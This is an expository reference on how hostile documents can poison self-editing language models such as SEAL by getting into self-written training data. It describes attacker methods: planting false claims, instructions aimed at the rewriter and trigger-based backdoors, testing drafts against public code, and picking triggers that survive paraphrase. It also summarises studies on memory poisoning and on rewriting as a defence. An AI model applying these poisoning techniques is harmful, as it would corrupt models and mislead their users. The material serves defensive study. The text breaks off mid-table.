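# Hostile documents and self-written training data in self-editing language models

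## How a self-editing model turns a document into weight changes

A self-editing language model reads a document, writes training material about it, and then changes its own weights by training on what it wrote. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds to any input. An ordinary chatbot's weights stay the same after release, so a report that a user pastes into a conversation doesn't change them. A self-editing model is designed to retain something from what it reads, which creates a security problem because documents come from many sources and some may be hostile. A hostile document is a text that an attacker wrote or altered so that a model that learns from it changes in a way the attacker wants. The model's rewriting might remove the attack, or it might carry the attack into the weights in a form that is harder to recognise.

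Which of these happens depends partly on which text the model trains on and whether anything tests the result. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced the main example of self-editing, a method from MIT called SEAL.

### Fine-tuning, adapters and synthetic data

Fine-tuning means taking a model that has already learned from a huge body of text and training it further on a small one. The training algorithm cuts a text into word fragments (tokens) x₁, x₂, …, x_T and computes a loss:

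L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

θ stands for the weights, and p_θ for the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The algorithm shifts θ slightly in the direction that lowers L, which makes the text more probable under the model. The formula has no term for whether the text is true or who wrote it.

Changing every weight is slow and takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses W + (α/r)BA, where B is a matrix with only r columns, A is a matrix with only r rows, and α is a fixed scaling number. A 4,000-by-4,000 matrix W holds 16 million numbers, while B and A together hold 256,000 at r = 32. An adapter can be stored in its own file, so an operator who finds a problem with it can delete it. Undoing the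 change is harder once the operator has merged the adapter into W.

Synthetic data is training text written by a model. Developers use it because a short document is poor training material, since it may state each fact only once and in one wording. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes using synthetic data to encode a small, specialised collection of documents in a model's weights. GPT-4 wrote the text, and a far weaker model learned from it. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) found that question-and-answer pairs taught an 8-billion-parameter model better than synthetic documents did when the same generator produced both, and proposed mixing the two. In SEAL, one model both writes the text and learns from it, and is then trained to write better material for itself.

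### The SEAL loop

SEAL calls the material a self-edit. One pass through the method goes like this:

1. The model, with weights θ, reads a context C (a passage, say) and samples a self-edit: SE ~ LM_θ(· | C).
2. A fine-tuning step, the inner update, applies the self-edit and yields new weights: θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.
3. The updated model takes a test τ. For a passage, τ is a set of questions with reference answers, and the model has to answer without seeing the passage.
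4. The self-edit earns a reward r of 1 if the update improved the result on τ, and 0 if it did not.
5. The outer loop, which is reinforcement learning, makes the model more likely to write self-edits like those that earned a reward.

Zweiger and colleagues first tried two standard reinforcement learning algorithms for the last step, PPO and GRPO, and found the training unstable. They settled on a simpler one, ReST-EM: sample several self-edits, throw away those that earned nothing, and fine-tune on the rest. This is less of a shortcut than it looks. The reward depends on θ, because the weights that wrote the self-edit are also the weights that the self-edit modifies, and no gradient can pass through the test. If one treats the reward as a constant, the gradient of the outer loop's loss for N contexts with M self-edits each is approximately

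−(1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ ∇ log p_θ(SEᵢⱼ | Cᵢ)

Every term with r = 0 vanishes. What remains is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient on the successful self-edits.

For passages, the team used a stricter rule than accepting any improvement. The model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The team tested each self-edit in three separate inner updates and kept only the one with the best average score for its passage. Each round required 750 inner updates, which took about six hours on two H100 graphics processors, and training consisted of two rounds.

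*Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a later proposal for models that edit their own weights, notes that SEAL discards the adapted weights after each episode, so the copy of the model that learned a given passage is not kept after it is tested. SEAL does keep the fifty winning self-edits from each round, and it trains the model to produce each one when given a prompt containing the corresponding passage. A hostile document in this phase would therefore mainly affect how the model writes self-edits, while the same document in later use, where the operator keeps the adapted weights θ′, would affect what the model believes or does.

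### One passage, line by line

Take an invented passage of two sentences: "The Hallin ferry began running in 1921. Ice stopped it every winter until 1934, when the county bought a boat with a steel hull." SEAL's standard prompt tells the model to "produce a list of implications derived directly or indirectly from the content". A plausible response, again invented, would be:

- The Hallin ferry started service in 1921.
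- Before 1934, the Hallin ferry did not run in winter.
- The Hallin ferry's earlier boat did not have a steel hull.
- A steel hull let the Hallin ferry run through ice.
- The county was responsible for the Hallin ferry.

The first two lines restate the passage. The next two are reasonable inferences. The last goes further than the text, since a county can pay for a boat without running the service. SEAL splits the response at the line breaks and makes each line a separate training document, with no label to distinguish restatements from guesses and no mention of the source. With the settings that Zweiger and colleagues chose for single passages (a LoRA adapter of rank 32, one line at a time, ten passes over the data), these five lines produce fifty small weight changes. The model then answers a test question such as "In what year did the Hallin ferry first run through the winter?"

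The pipeline does not check the content of a self-edit before the inner update. Its only rule for removing text applies to comparison data from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that tended to open with filler such as "Sure, here is the list". If the second line of GPT-4.1's output begins with "1.", the rule deletes the first line.

### What the self-edits gained

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and SQuAD, a collection of short encyclopedia passages with questions. The test set had 200 passages and 974 questions, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. In one condition, the model trained on a single passage at a time. In the other, it trained on all 200 in one run and then answered every question.

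| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and self-edits, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely improved recall. Adding implications the model wrote itself raised recall 7 points above the base model, and the outer loop added roughly another 7. GPT-4.1's material came close to SEAL's for a single passage, but when the model had to learn 200 passages together, it fell below even the self-edits the model wrote before reinforcement. Zweiger and colleagues report that the reinforced model came to write longer, more detailed self-edits that break a passage into small, easily learned facts.

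The choice of prompt mattered about as much as the reinforcement learning. When prompted to rewrite the passage several times instead of listing implications, the model scored 49.4% before any reinforcement learning, more than the fully trained implications model, and 55.6% after two rounds. The gain from two rounds varied between prompts. It was 2.5 points for a "long list" of implications and 11.4 for a question-and-answer format. A rewrite presumably stays closer to the source's wording than a list of implications does, so the best-scoring version of SEAL may also alter a document least.

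A second set of experiments used puzzles from ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The self-edit here is a form rather than prose. The model, the small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, switches on or off four ways of making extra examples from the grids (basic transformations such as rotations and flips, changes of size, chains of transformations, and repeats), chooses whether the loss covers all tokens or only the answer, and sets the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, or epochs. Existing software then builds the training set. After one round of reinforcement learning on 11 puzzles, the model wrote five forms for each of eight new puzzles, and 29 of the 40 led to a correct answer. Zweiger and colleagues report this as a 72.5% success rate, compared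 with 20% without reinforcement learning and 0% when the model saw the examples in its prompt but did no training. A hand-tuned configuration solved all eight puzzles, because the team had picked puzzles that it could solve. The result therefore measures how well the model chooses settings and is only weak evidence of how well it solves puzzles.

Hostile documents raise quite different issues in the two versions. In the ARC version, the model never rewrites the examples, so it has no chance to remove anything from them that way. Bad examples would enter the training set along with their rotated copies.

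### Whether the original passage goes around the rewrite

Even in the passage version, no rewrite can keep the attacker's words out of the training data if SEAL also trains on the original document.

The published description of SEAL is inconsistent about whether the model trains on the original passage as well as the text it generates. In the introduction, Zweiger and colleagues contrast fine-tuning on the passage with fine-tuning on synthetic data, suggesting that SEAL uses only the synthetic data. Their appendix on data generation describes splitting the model's output into lines but mentions no step that adds the passage. Their method section, however, places SEAL within an approach that fine-tunes on both. They also describe one baseline, which trains on the passage plus self-edits from the model before reinforcement learning, as otherwise "the same setup as SEAL". The released code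 uses both. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) worked from that code and report in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* that it joins the self-edit to the original passage before the inner update.

SEAL trains on the verbatim document as well as the self-edit. Any argument that self-editing filters out attacks therefore applies only to a variant that leaves the document out of training. Evidence on how rewriting changes an attack is still relevant to SEAL, but only to the self-written half of its training data.

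Training on the passage alone raised accuracy by less than a point, but the verbatim half may still matter. The accuracy figure measures answers to factual questions, not whether ten passes over a text teach a model to reproduce its phrases, take on its slant or react to an unusual word in it. An attacker may care about those effects more than about recall.

Cheong and colleagues left out the original passage to see what the synthetic text contributed by itself. Training Qwen3-8B on rewrites alone gave 50.3% on the 200 test passages before any reinforcement learning, but the score fell to 40.7% over four rounds. Implications alone started at 20.3% and reached 27.4%. Cheong and colleagues suggest that the original passage may have kept the model stable, and that repeated training on self-written text lets it drift. They also changed the model, the grader and the number of self-edits kept per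 passage, so how much the passage contributes remains unclear. Still, the starting score for rewrites roughly equals what SEAL got from the same prompt on the older model with the passage included, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to drop the passage as a precaution.

### Training with a test, use without one

MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* compares SEAL to a student who writes several study sheets, takes a quiz on each and memorises the best one. The comparison fits the training phase but is misleading about what happens afterwards.

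During training, every passage comes with questions and reference answers, and a self-edit that doesn't help gets no reinforcement. In the evaluation, which most closely resembles later use, the trained model writes a self-edit and the inner update applies it. The questions are used only to score the finished update and don't affect whether it happens. In the 200-passage condition, the model wrote five self-edits for each passage, and all five went into the training set regardless of quality.

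A document that a user uploads has no reference answers attached. Zweiger and colleagues list this as a limitation of SEAL, because the outer loop can't run on unlabelled text. They propose that the model could write its own test questions while the document is still in view. An operator could add a check after each inner update, for instance by asking the model a fixed set of questions on unrelated subjects and rejecting the update if the answers change. SEAL has no such check. It also has no protection against forgetting earlier learning as updates accumulate, which the team observed over a short series of passages.

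### Successors in 2026

Most of the work that builds directly on SEAL lets the model make more of the decisions. Cheong and colleagues let it write the instructions for its own self-edits and choose the main training settings. Their better variant, which showed the model a record of earlier successes and failures, peaked at 45.1% on the test passages, below the 50.3% of the plain rewrite prompt. In that variant's first attempt, the model picked a learning rate that was too high, and accuracy after the update was 4.4%. A self-edit can thus do serious damage through its training settings alone.

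In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the model reads a passage and lists which of its own layers should receive adapters. The training text consists of implications that a frozen SEAL model wrote in advance. During training, the system tries ten choices of layers per passage and keeps the best. In the evaluation, it makes one choice and commits it. As in SEAL, updates are tested only during training, but this system keeps each update and builds the next on top of it. Wang and colleagues also offer a reward for text that has no questions attached. It is log p_θ′(c) − log p_θ(c), the amount by which the update raises the log-probability of the document c, minus a penalty for forgetting earlier documents. This reward removes the need for reference answers, but it doesn't measure whether the document is true.

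*Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026) gives a model five training methods, including SEAL, to use as it works through a stream of queries. The model decides whether to train and by which method, and it saves each result as a separate adapter that it can load again later. This choice matters because running SEAL on every query raised accuracy on questions about passages from 4% to about 47%, but lowered it from 53% to 16% in mathematics and from 25% to 1% in coding. With the learned policy, overall accuracy rose from 26% to 51%. The saved adapters are relevant to attacks because an adapter trained on one user's document remains available for later queries. Lu and Kankanhalli measured usefulness and the computation required, but did not test hostile inputs.

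Other recent systems also edit their own weights, but without training on self-written text as SEAL does. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, the model writes a program that constructs the weight change directly, and the change becomes permanent only if the edited model solves more held-out problems. SEAL has no such check. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model diagnosed its own failures and edited the weights behind them in one conversation, without gradients. Because neither system trains on text it wrote, evidence about poisoned training text has little bearing on them.

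### How close any of this is to deployment

Adam Zweiger, one of SEAL's two lead developers, told MIT News in late 2025 that "fully deployed self-adapting models are still far off". A year later, the closest to such a deployment is probably a method from the company Interval. *Microfitting* (Ryan, Devine and colleagues, 2026) generates forty synthetic questions and answers from each of an organisation's documents and trains one adapter per document on a frozen 284-billion-parameter model. An automatic process revises how the questions are written based on how well earlier adapters performed. In three successive tests, each on ten new documents, the adapters raised accuracy by 15 to 19.5 points. The method can process several hundred documents a night on a two-GPU workstation on the customer's premises. However, the test workload was simulated, and the developers describe no live customer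 system.

Microfitting differs from SEAL in ways that would change an attack. The original document stays in the prompt when users ask about it, so the adapter changes how the model uses the document and does not have to replace it. The adapter also loads only for questions about its own document, which should limit the harm from a hostile one. But ten documents at a time share a working copy of a hypernetwork, a network that outputs an adapter's weights. The questions about all ten documents train that copy, which then produces all ten adapters, so a hostile document could in principle affect the other nine. Ryan and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from training in batches, but none of their documents were hostile.

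No company appears to have announced a product in which a model writes its own training data from users' documents and then trains on it, but businesses can already buy services that do part of this with data from other sources. In April, Snowflake announced in *Fine-tuning arctic-extract models (General availability)* (2026) that customers can fine-tune a document-reading model on their own files, using a training dataset they supply. *CLaaS* (2026) proposes a service that keeps updating an adapter from an agent's interactions at work and their rewards, and reloads the adapter while the agent runs. It does not turn documents into self-written training text. A speaker at the 2026 World's Fair of AI Engineer, an industry conference, said that many enterprises had no live learning loop yet and that others were beginning to update models while those models serve customers.

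## What a hostile document can change in the training data

An attacker who wants to change a self-editing model from outside has to work through a document. The attacker considered here controls some or all of the text the model reads, but not the rewriting prompt, the weights or the training code. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents that update themselves, makes nearly the same assumptions. Its attacker can reach at least one input, such as a document the agent retrieves, and may know roughly how the agent learns, but has no direct access to weights or training infrastructure. The attacker also doesn't need continued access. Lin and colleagues argue that if the effect of one input persists in the weights, a person with ordinary user access can do lasting damage that would otherwise require tampering with the model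 before its release.

An attacker can often gain partial control of a document easily, for example by editing a public wiki or a shared company file, or by posting in a comment section. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines attackers who place text on web pages they don't own or operate, and tracks whether that text survives crawling, extraction and quality filtering and ends up in training data. An attacker who writes the whole document has more freedom, but someone still has to give it to the model.

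The attacker can also test a document before releasing it. SEAL's prompts, code and base model are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can generate self-edits from a draft document and revise the draft until the self-edits contain the payload.

These assumptions exclude attackers who choose the training examples themselves. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, studied such attackers against models that train briefly on supplied text before answering and then discard the new weights. They found that a handful of harmful examples could undo much of a model's safety training. In self-editing, an attacker can influence at least part of the training data only through the model's own rewriting.

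### Four payloads

The payload is the part of a hostile document meant to reach the weights. The invented passage about the Hallin ferry, which began running in 1921 and stopped for ice every winter until 1934, can carry a harmless version of each kind:

- A false claim: the passage gives the ferry's first year as 1931.
- An instruction to the writer: a note at the foot of the page asks anyone summarising it to mention the ferry's café in every sentence.
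- An example to copy: the page ends with a sample question about the timetable and an answer in rhyme.
- A slant: every fact is correct, but the page calls the ferry's delays "understandable" and the rival bus company's delays "typical".

A false claim can enter the training data even when the model behaves normally. SEAL prompts the model to write a document's implications, so if the document gives the wrong date of 1931, the model may infer that ice was a problem for the ferry for only about three years, which is a second false statement that the attacker never wrote.

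An instruction can affect the self-edit in two ways. The model may obey it, so that the café turns up even in lines about the steel hull, or it may copy the note into the self-edit, in which case the inner update trains the model to produce the note. It may also do both. *AI Worming through Word* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack that Håkon Måløy found on Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. Hidden instructions in a source document can make Copilot alter the draft and copy the instructions into it, so that the new document can affect the next one. The attack doesn't change Copilot's weights, but it is relevant here because a self-edit is also text that a model drafts from a source.

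Examples for the model to copy matter most when the self-edit consists of questions and answers, and in SEAL's puzzle version, which has no rewriting step. A slant is hard for a reviewer to remove because there is no single sentence to delete.

An attacker can combine payloads. In *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), the attacker plants text containing a false claim about an assistant's user, for example that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. The attacker also uses the text to try to make the assistant save that claim to memory.

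A model can make an honest sentence misleading by rewriting it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, argue that legitimate information becomes unsafe when an update gives it more persistence, authority or scope than it had. Suppose a page reads "According to the operator's brochure, the Hallin ferry is never late", and the self-edit contains the line "The Hallin ferry is never late." The original sentence is true if the brochure makes that claim, but the self-edit turns it into an unsupported statement of fact by removing the attribution that would give a reader reason to doubt it.

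### Filtering and laundering as measurements

Filtering means that rewriting leaves the payload with less influence on the weights than training on the original document would. To measure it, an experimenter can train four copies of the same model, on the hostile document, on a clean version of that document, and on a self-edit from each. The attack success rate A is the share of test prompts on which a trained copy shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. The payload's effect by each route is then:

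E_document = A(hostile document) − A(clean document)

E_self-edit = A(self-edit from hostile document) − A(self-edit from clean document)

Rewriting filters the payload if E_self-edit is smaller than E_document.

The clean copies are necessary because training can make a model less safe even without an attacker. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that every model it tested became less safe after training on self-generated data. Antonelli and colleagues trained a model on only the harmful request it was about to answer, and the share of such requests it complied with at least once in ten tries rose from 4% to 17% on average. Without a clean copy for comparison, an experimenter would blame the document for harm caused by the training itself. Antonelli and colleagues also found that models trained on very little text sometimes produced broken output that automatic judges mistook for harmful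 answers, which inflated success rates by up to 13 percentage points. SEAL makes ten passes over a few lines of text, so a test of it could have the same problem.

Laundering means that the payload reaches the training data but rewriting removes the marks that could reveal it, such as an odd phrase, a doubtful source or a visible command. Measuring it takes more than the survival rate, which is the share of payloads still present in any form in the self-edit. If some payloads survive, the experimenter can give the original documents and the self-edits to the same reviewer or detection program and compare how often it finds the payload in each, at the same false-alarm rate. Laundering has occurred if the surviving payloads are harder to find in the self-edits than in the originals.

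When a model rewrites a hostile document as training data, it can both weaken the payload and hide it. For example, rewriting might halve the payload's influence but make what remains almost impossible to spot. An operator might accept that for a trivial falsehood but not for a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present.

### When rewriting dilutes a payload

The simplest way for rewriting to weaken a payload is to surround it with more harmless text. Let p be the hostile share of the document's statements and s the survival rate. Let m_h be the number of training statements the model writes for each surviving hostile claim, and m_b the average number it writes for each benign claim. The hostile share of the self-edit is then

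p·s·m_h / (p·s·m_h + (1 − p)·m_b)

The ratio of hostile to benign statements starts at p/(1 − p), and rewriting multiplies it by s·m_h/m_b. Rewriting therefore reduces the share of hostile statements only if s·m_h is less than m_b.

Take a document of ten statements with one hostile, so p = 0.1, and let the model write three lines per benign claim.

| | Survival rate s | Lines per surviving hostile claim m_h | Hostile lines expected | Benign lines | Hostile share |
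| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original document | – | – | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Payload often dropped | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 | 27 | about 4% |
| Payload kept and elaborated | 0.9 | 6 | 5.4 | 27 | about 17% |

The formula and numbers are an illustration made for this reference, and no experiment has measured all of these quantities in SEAL. They show that a survival rate below 1 is not enough to reassure an operator, because many inferences drawn from a claim can more than offset the times the model drops it. SEAL's released code also trains on the original document. If every statement counts equally, adding the ten original statements changes the two results to roughly 6% and 15%.

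When the attacker wrote every statement in the document, p is 1 and the formula gives a hostile share of 1 for any survival rate above zero. The document contains no benign statements to dilute the payload, although other documents in the same training run may dilute it.

The share of hostile lines may also be a poor measure of the risk. In the "often dropped" row it falls by more than half, but the expected number of hostile lines rises from 1 to 1.2. Anthropic tested whether the number or the share matters when poisoned documents enter a model's initial training, using models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The larger models trained on proportionally more clean text, so 250 documents made up a smaller share of their data, but that number was enough to plant a backdoor at every size. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish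 in response to a rare trigger phrase. A false claim about a ferry may behave differently, because clean text can contradict it.

Sampling several self-edits from a hostile document gives its payload more chances to enter the training data. When SEAL trained on 200 passages together, it used five self-edits for each passage. If a payload appears in each self-edit independently with probability 0.4, the chance that it appears in at least one of the five is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. This overstates the chance, because self-edits that one model writes from the same document are not independent.

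The formula also leaves out how strongly the model learns each statement. Six paraphrases of a surprising claim may have a larger or smaller effect on the weights than six paraphrases of something the model already knew. The formula also provides no good way to count a slant, which may slightly affect all thirty lines without making any of them false, or an instruction that the model obeys throughout the self-edit.

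### The nearest experiments

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives hostile documents to SEAL, or to a close relative that fine-tunes on its own rewrites of a document, and measures what ends up in the weights. Zweiger et al. and Cheong et al. both used ordinary encyclopedia passages. The evidence about how hostile documents affect SEAL is therefore indirect.

Lin and colleagues describe how injected text enters an agent's training data and becomes encoded in its weights, and they write that the training loop makes any passing hostile signal permanent. They tested two agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes, but not SEAL. Hermes retained all 40 of the attack payloads they tried, which is a worrying result for Hermes. But "any" is too strong for a system with a rewriting step, because the payload first has to survive the rewrite.

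Pulipaka and colleagues come closest to measuring that survival. They studied assistants that write notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. The attacker could add text to a document but couldn't see the assistant's weights, system prompt or stored memories. One language model proposed wordings for the attack, another criticised the failures, and the search kept wordings that worked across many documents and false memories. The team then tested 700 pairs of document and goal, with documents drawn from news articles, legal filings, code and other sources. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant's note preserved the attacker's meaning, so the success rate in effect measures how often that meaning survived.

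The rates below are for the 500 pairs meant to change an assistant's beliefs, preferences or conversation. The first two columns cover assistants that wrote their own notes. In the third, a separate program wrote the notes after monitoring the conversation.

| Assistant | Planted user review | Optimised wording | Optimised wording, separate note-writer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 75.0% |
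| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 64.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% | 54.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% | 86.4% |

The survival rate evidently depends on the attacker's wording and the operator's prompt as well as on the model. GPT-5.5 went from almost immune to almost defenceless when the attacker changed the wording. An optimised warning in the operator's prompt against saving memories from outside documents cut GPT-5.5's rate to 1.2% and Kimi's to 6.2%, but the rates rose to 15.2% and 64.6% after the attackers repeated their search against the new prompt. An operator of a self-editing model also controls the rewriting prompt and could try the same defence there.

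It is uncertain how far these rates carry over to SEAL. An assistant choosing what to remember about a user can ignore nearly all of a document, whereas SEAL prompts the model to write out what the passage implies, so a plain false claim may get into a self-edit without any special wording. A false memory also has no effect until the system retrieves it. With GPT-5.5, this happened in 92% of later conversations on related subjects and 6% of those on unrelated ones. Updated weights, by contrast, are used for every answer while their adapter is loaded, and there is no note for the user to find and delete.

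In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of an attack that does change weights through the model's own output. In the method they attacked, a model answers each incoming prompt many times, treats the most common answer as correct and trains itself to give that answer more often. The team mixed jailbreak prompts, which try to draw harmful answers from a model, into a stream of competition mathematics problems. On one collection of jailbreaks, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's rate of harmful answers fell from 36% to 2%, because the model mostly refused and training reinforced the refusals. On another collection, the rate rose from 82% to 94%. Khattar and colleagues conclude that the training amplifies whatever the model already tends to do.

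Their smallest model fits this pattern less well. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 74% to zero on the same collection that made the 1.5-billion-parameter model worse. The team says refusals gain more than harmful answers because refusals tend to end in the same few words and so collect votes easily, while harmful answers vary. This may also explain the smallest model's result. SEAL doesn't use this kind of vote. Its fine-tuning step learns from whatever the self-edit contains, and the model is given the hostile text as a passage to rewrite rather than a request to answer. Still, the experiment suggests that a model's first reaction to hostile text matters a great deal when the model then trains on that reaction.

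*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports a more reassuring result for a different setup, in which the model that writes the synthetic data has learned from poisoned examples. The paper measures how much of the model's output is poisoned. Ordinary poisoning hardly spread, even when it made up 40% of the model's training data, because few of the queries used to generate new text concerned the poisoned subjects. A self-editing model starts clean but has the hostile document in its prompt as it writes, so its subject is bound to come up. The result becomes more relevant once an operator keeps the updated weights, because the model that learned from one hostile document then writes the self-edits for the next.

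## The view that rewriting removes the attack

The simplest argument that self-editing protects a model is that rewriting changes the words. A model can learn a backdoor only if the trigger appears in the training text in roughly the form the attacker will use later, and a model that restates a document in its own words is unlikely to keep a string of nonsense letters. People who take this view can also argue that a capable model will recognise harmful material and leave it out, and that most poison concerns narrow subjects that seldom come up when a model generates ordinary text.

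### What a paraphrase does to a trigger

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues tested how well four kinds of payload survive paraphrasing. They planted the payloads in web pages, split each page into paragraphs of at most 225 words, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They then checked what remained of the payloads, using roughly 260 to 310 pages for each kind.

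| What the attacker planted | Pages where it survived |
| --- | --- |
| Random characters in answer to a question with a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| A harmful question and answer: the trigger string | 6.7% |
| A harmful question and answer: the harmful content | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than its rival | 65.3% |

This is closer to SEAL than most of the evidence, because the rewriter's input is the poisoned document. The view that rewriting removes the attack is plainly right for exact strings. The main results used one short, meaningless trigger, and the other triggers the team tried survived at similar or lower rates.

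The 70% figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that a writer leaves out what it recognises as harmful. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, but the prompt here asked only for a paraphrase, and GPT-4o-mini mostly supplied one. Losing the trigger doesn't make such a payload safe, because a model trained on the paraphrased pages would see harmful answers with no trigger attached, which could make it more compliant in general. Graf and colleagues counted what survived but did not train models on the paraphrases, so they did not test whether this happens.

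### Rewriting a poisoned training set

In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) did train models on the rewritten text. They used five known backdoor attacks. One trigger is a made-up word placed at random in a request, while others are ordinary phrases at the start, such as a statement of the current year. One attack combines several triggers in the same request. For each attack, they took 800 training examples, half of them poisoned, and fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. They defined the attack success rate as how often the trained model did not refuse a prompt containing the trigger.

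In the defended runs, a separate model with 8 billion parameters rewrote every example before training. It was an "abliterated" model, which means that someone had altered it to suppress its refusals. An ordinary model might have declined to handle the harmful examples at all. The rewriter worked under several different prompts, of which these matter most here:

- Paraphrasing: the prompt asked for a paraphrase and nothing else.
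- Closed-book rewriting: the prompt warned that an attacker had put harmful content into the text, and asked for a version without any malicious intent, including the spreading of false information.
- Open-book rewriting: the prompt gave almost the same instructions and added three harmless examples. A search program chose the three that most resembled the text from a public collection.

The average attack success rates over the five attacks were as follows.

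| Defence | Llama 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.5% | 69.1% | 68.7% | 84.2% | 74.6% |
| Paraphrasing | 50.3% | 37.7% | 29.1% | 47.0% | 41.0% |
| Closed-book rewriting | 45.9% | 35.6% | 28.5% | 50.8% | 40.2% |
| Open-book rewriting | 31.2% | 30.4% | 16.5% | 44.6% | 30.7% |

Plain paraphrasing did almost as well as rewriting with a safety instruction, and on the largest model it did slightly better. Most of the protection against backdoors therefore seems to come from changing the words, with telling the rewriter to look for an attack adding very little. That is encouraging for SEAL, whose prompt doesn't mention safety. The harmless examples brought the average down by another 9.5 points.

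Rewriting also compared well with defences that act later. CROW, which changes the fine-tuning process to make a model's layers behave more consistently, left an average attack success rate of 68.6%. CleanGen, which filters out suspicious tokens as the trained model writes its answer, left 49.0%. CleanGen did narrowly beat open-book rewriting on Qwen 7B. On the largest model, training and testing took 4.7 minutes without a defence, 6.5 with open-book rewriting and almost 34 with CleanGen.

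Even so, the attack still succeeds on 30.7% of triggered prompts. Some of these successes may not depend on the trigger. Halloran and Bhatt report no matching run on clean data, so the averages may include compliance that fine-tuning causes by itself. They also report results only for prompts that contain the trigger. If rewriting had broken the link between the trigger and the harmful answers but left those answers in the training set, the model could have learned to comply with or without the trigger, and the success rate would look the same.

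The averages also combine triggers that probably survive rewriting at different rates. A paraphrase can easily drop a made-up word, but a faithful paraphrase of a sentence about the current year has to keep the year. An attacker who expects a rewrite would therefore choose a trigger that is part of the text's meaning.

Halloran and Bhatt also checked whether rewriting spoils good training data. They rewrote an ordinary collection of instructions and answers and trained the same four models on the results. On average across seven general benchmarks, the models trained on open-book rewrites did at least as well as those trained on the originals. However, these benchmarks measure skills such as following instructions and common-sense reasoning, not whether a rewritten text still teaches the facts in it, which is the purpose of a self-edit.

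### What the open-book theorem assumes

Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that open-book rewriting is safer than the closed-book kind. The proof treats the rewriter as being in one of two hidden states, benign (B) or malicious (M), each with its own way of continuing a text. Let c⁻ be the closed-book prompt, which consists of the instruction and the text to rewrite. Let c⁺ be the same prompt with harmless examples b added. Bayes' theorem then gives

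P(B | c⁺) / P(M | c⁺) = [P(b | B) / P(b | M)] × [P(B | c⁻) / P(M | c⁻)]

Harmless examples are more likely to occur in the benign state than in the malicious one, so the first factor on the right is greater than 1. Adding the examples therefore raises the odds that the rewriter is in the benign state. The gain in the probability of a harmless rewrite is

[P(harmless | B) − P(harmless | M)] × [P(B | c⁺) − P(B | c⁻)]

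Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rewriter has a 60% chance of being in the benign state without examples. If it writes harmless text 95% of the time in that state and 40% of the time in the other, 73% of its rewrites are harmless. If the examples are twice as likely in the benign state as in the other, the odds of the benign state double from 1.5 to 3, its probability rises to 75%, and about 81% of rewrites are harmless. If the examples are only 1% more likely in the benign state, the share of harmless rewrites stays at about 73%.

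So the theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and it depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the examples affect the rewriter only by shifting it between the two states, but a real model might also copy phrases from them or lose track of the text it is rewriting. The first formula also treats the examples as independent of that text once the state is known, even though the search program picks them because they resemble it. The second step has a smaller gap. In the proof, the benign state produces harmless text at least as often as the malicious state, but a strict improvement requires it to do so more often.

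The theorem covers harmlessness, not truth, which is the bigger problem for self-editing. A calm, encyclopedic sentence that wrongly gives 1931 as the Hallin ferry's first year looks harmless, and three examples of polite, helpful answers contain no information about the right date. An operator could instead retrieve trusted passages on the same subject, which might expose the error, but Halloran and Bhatt did not test that.

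### Attacks without a trigger

Paraphrasing can disrupt much less of an attack that has no trigger. Halloran and Bhatt built a training set of 5,000 examples, 98% of them harmless and 2% harmful requests with compliant answers. They then gave each trained model 323 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether a model refuses. The table shows the attack success rates.

| | Llama 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
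| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
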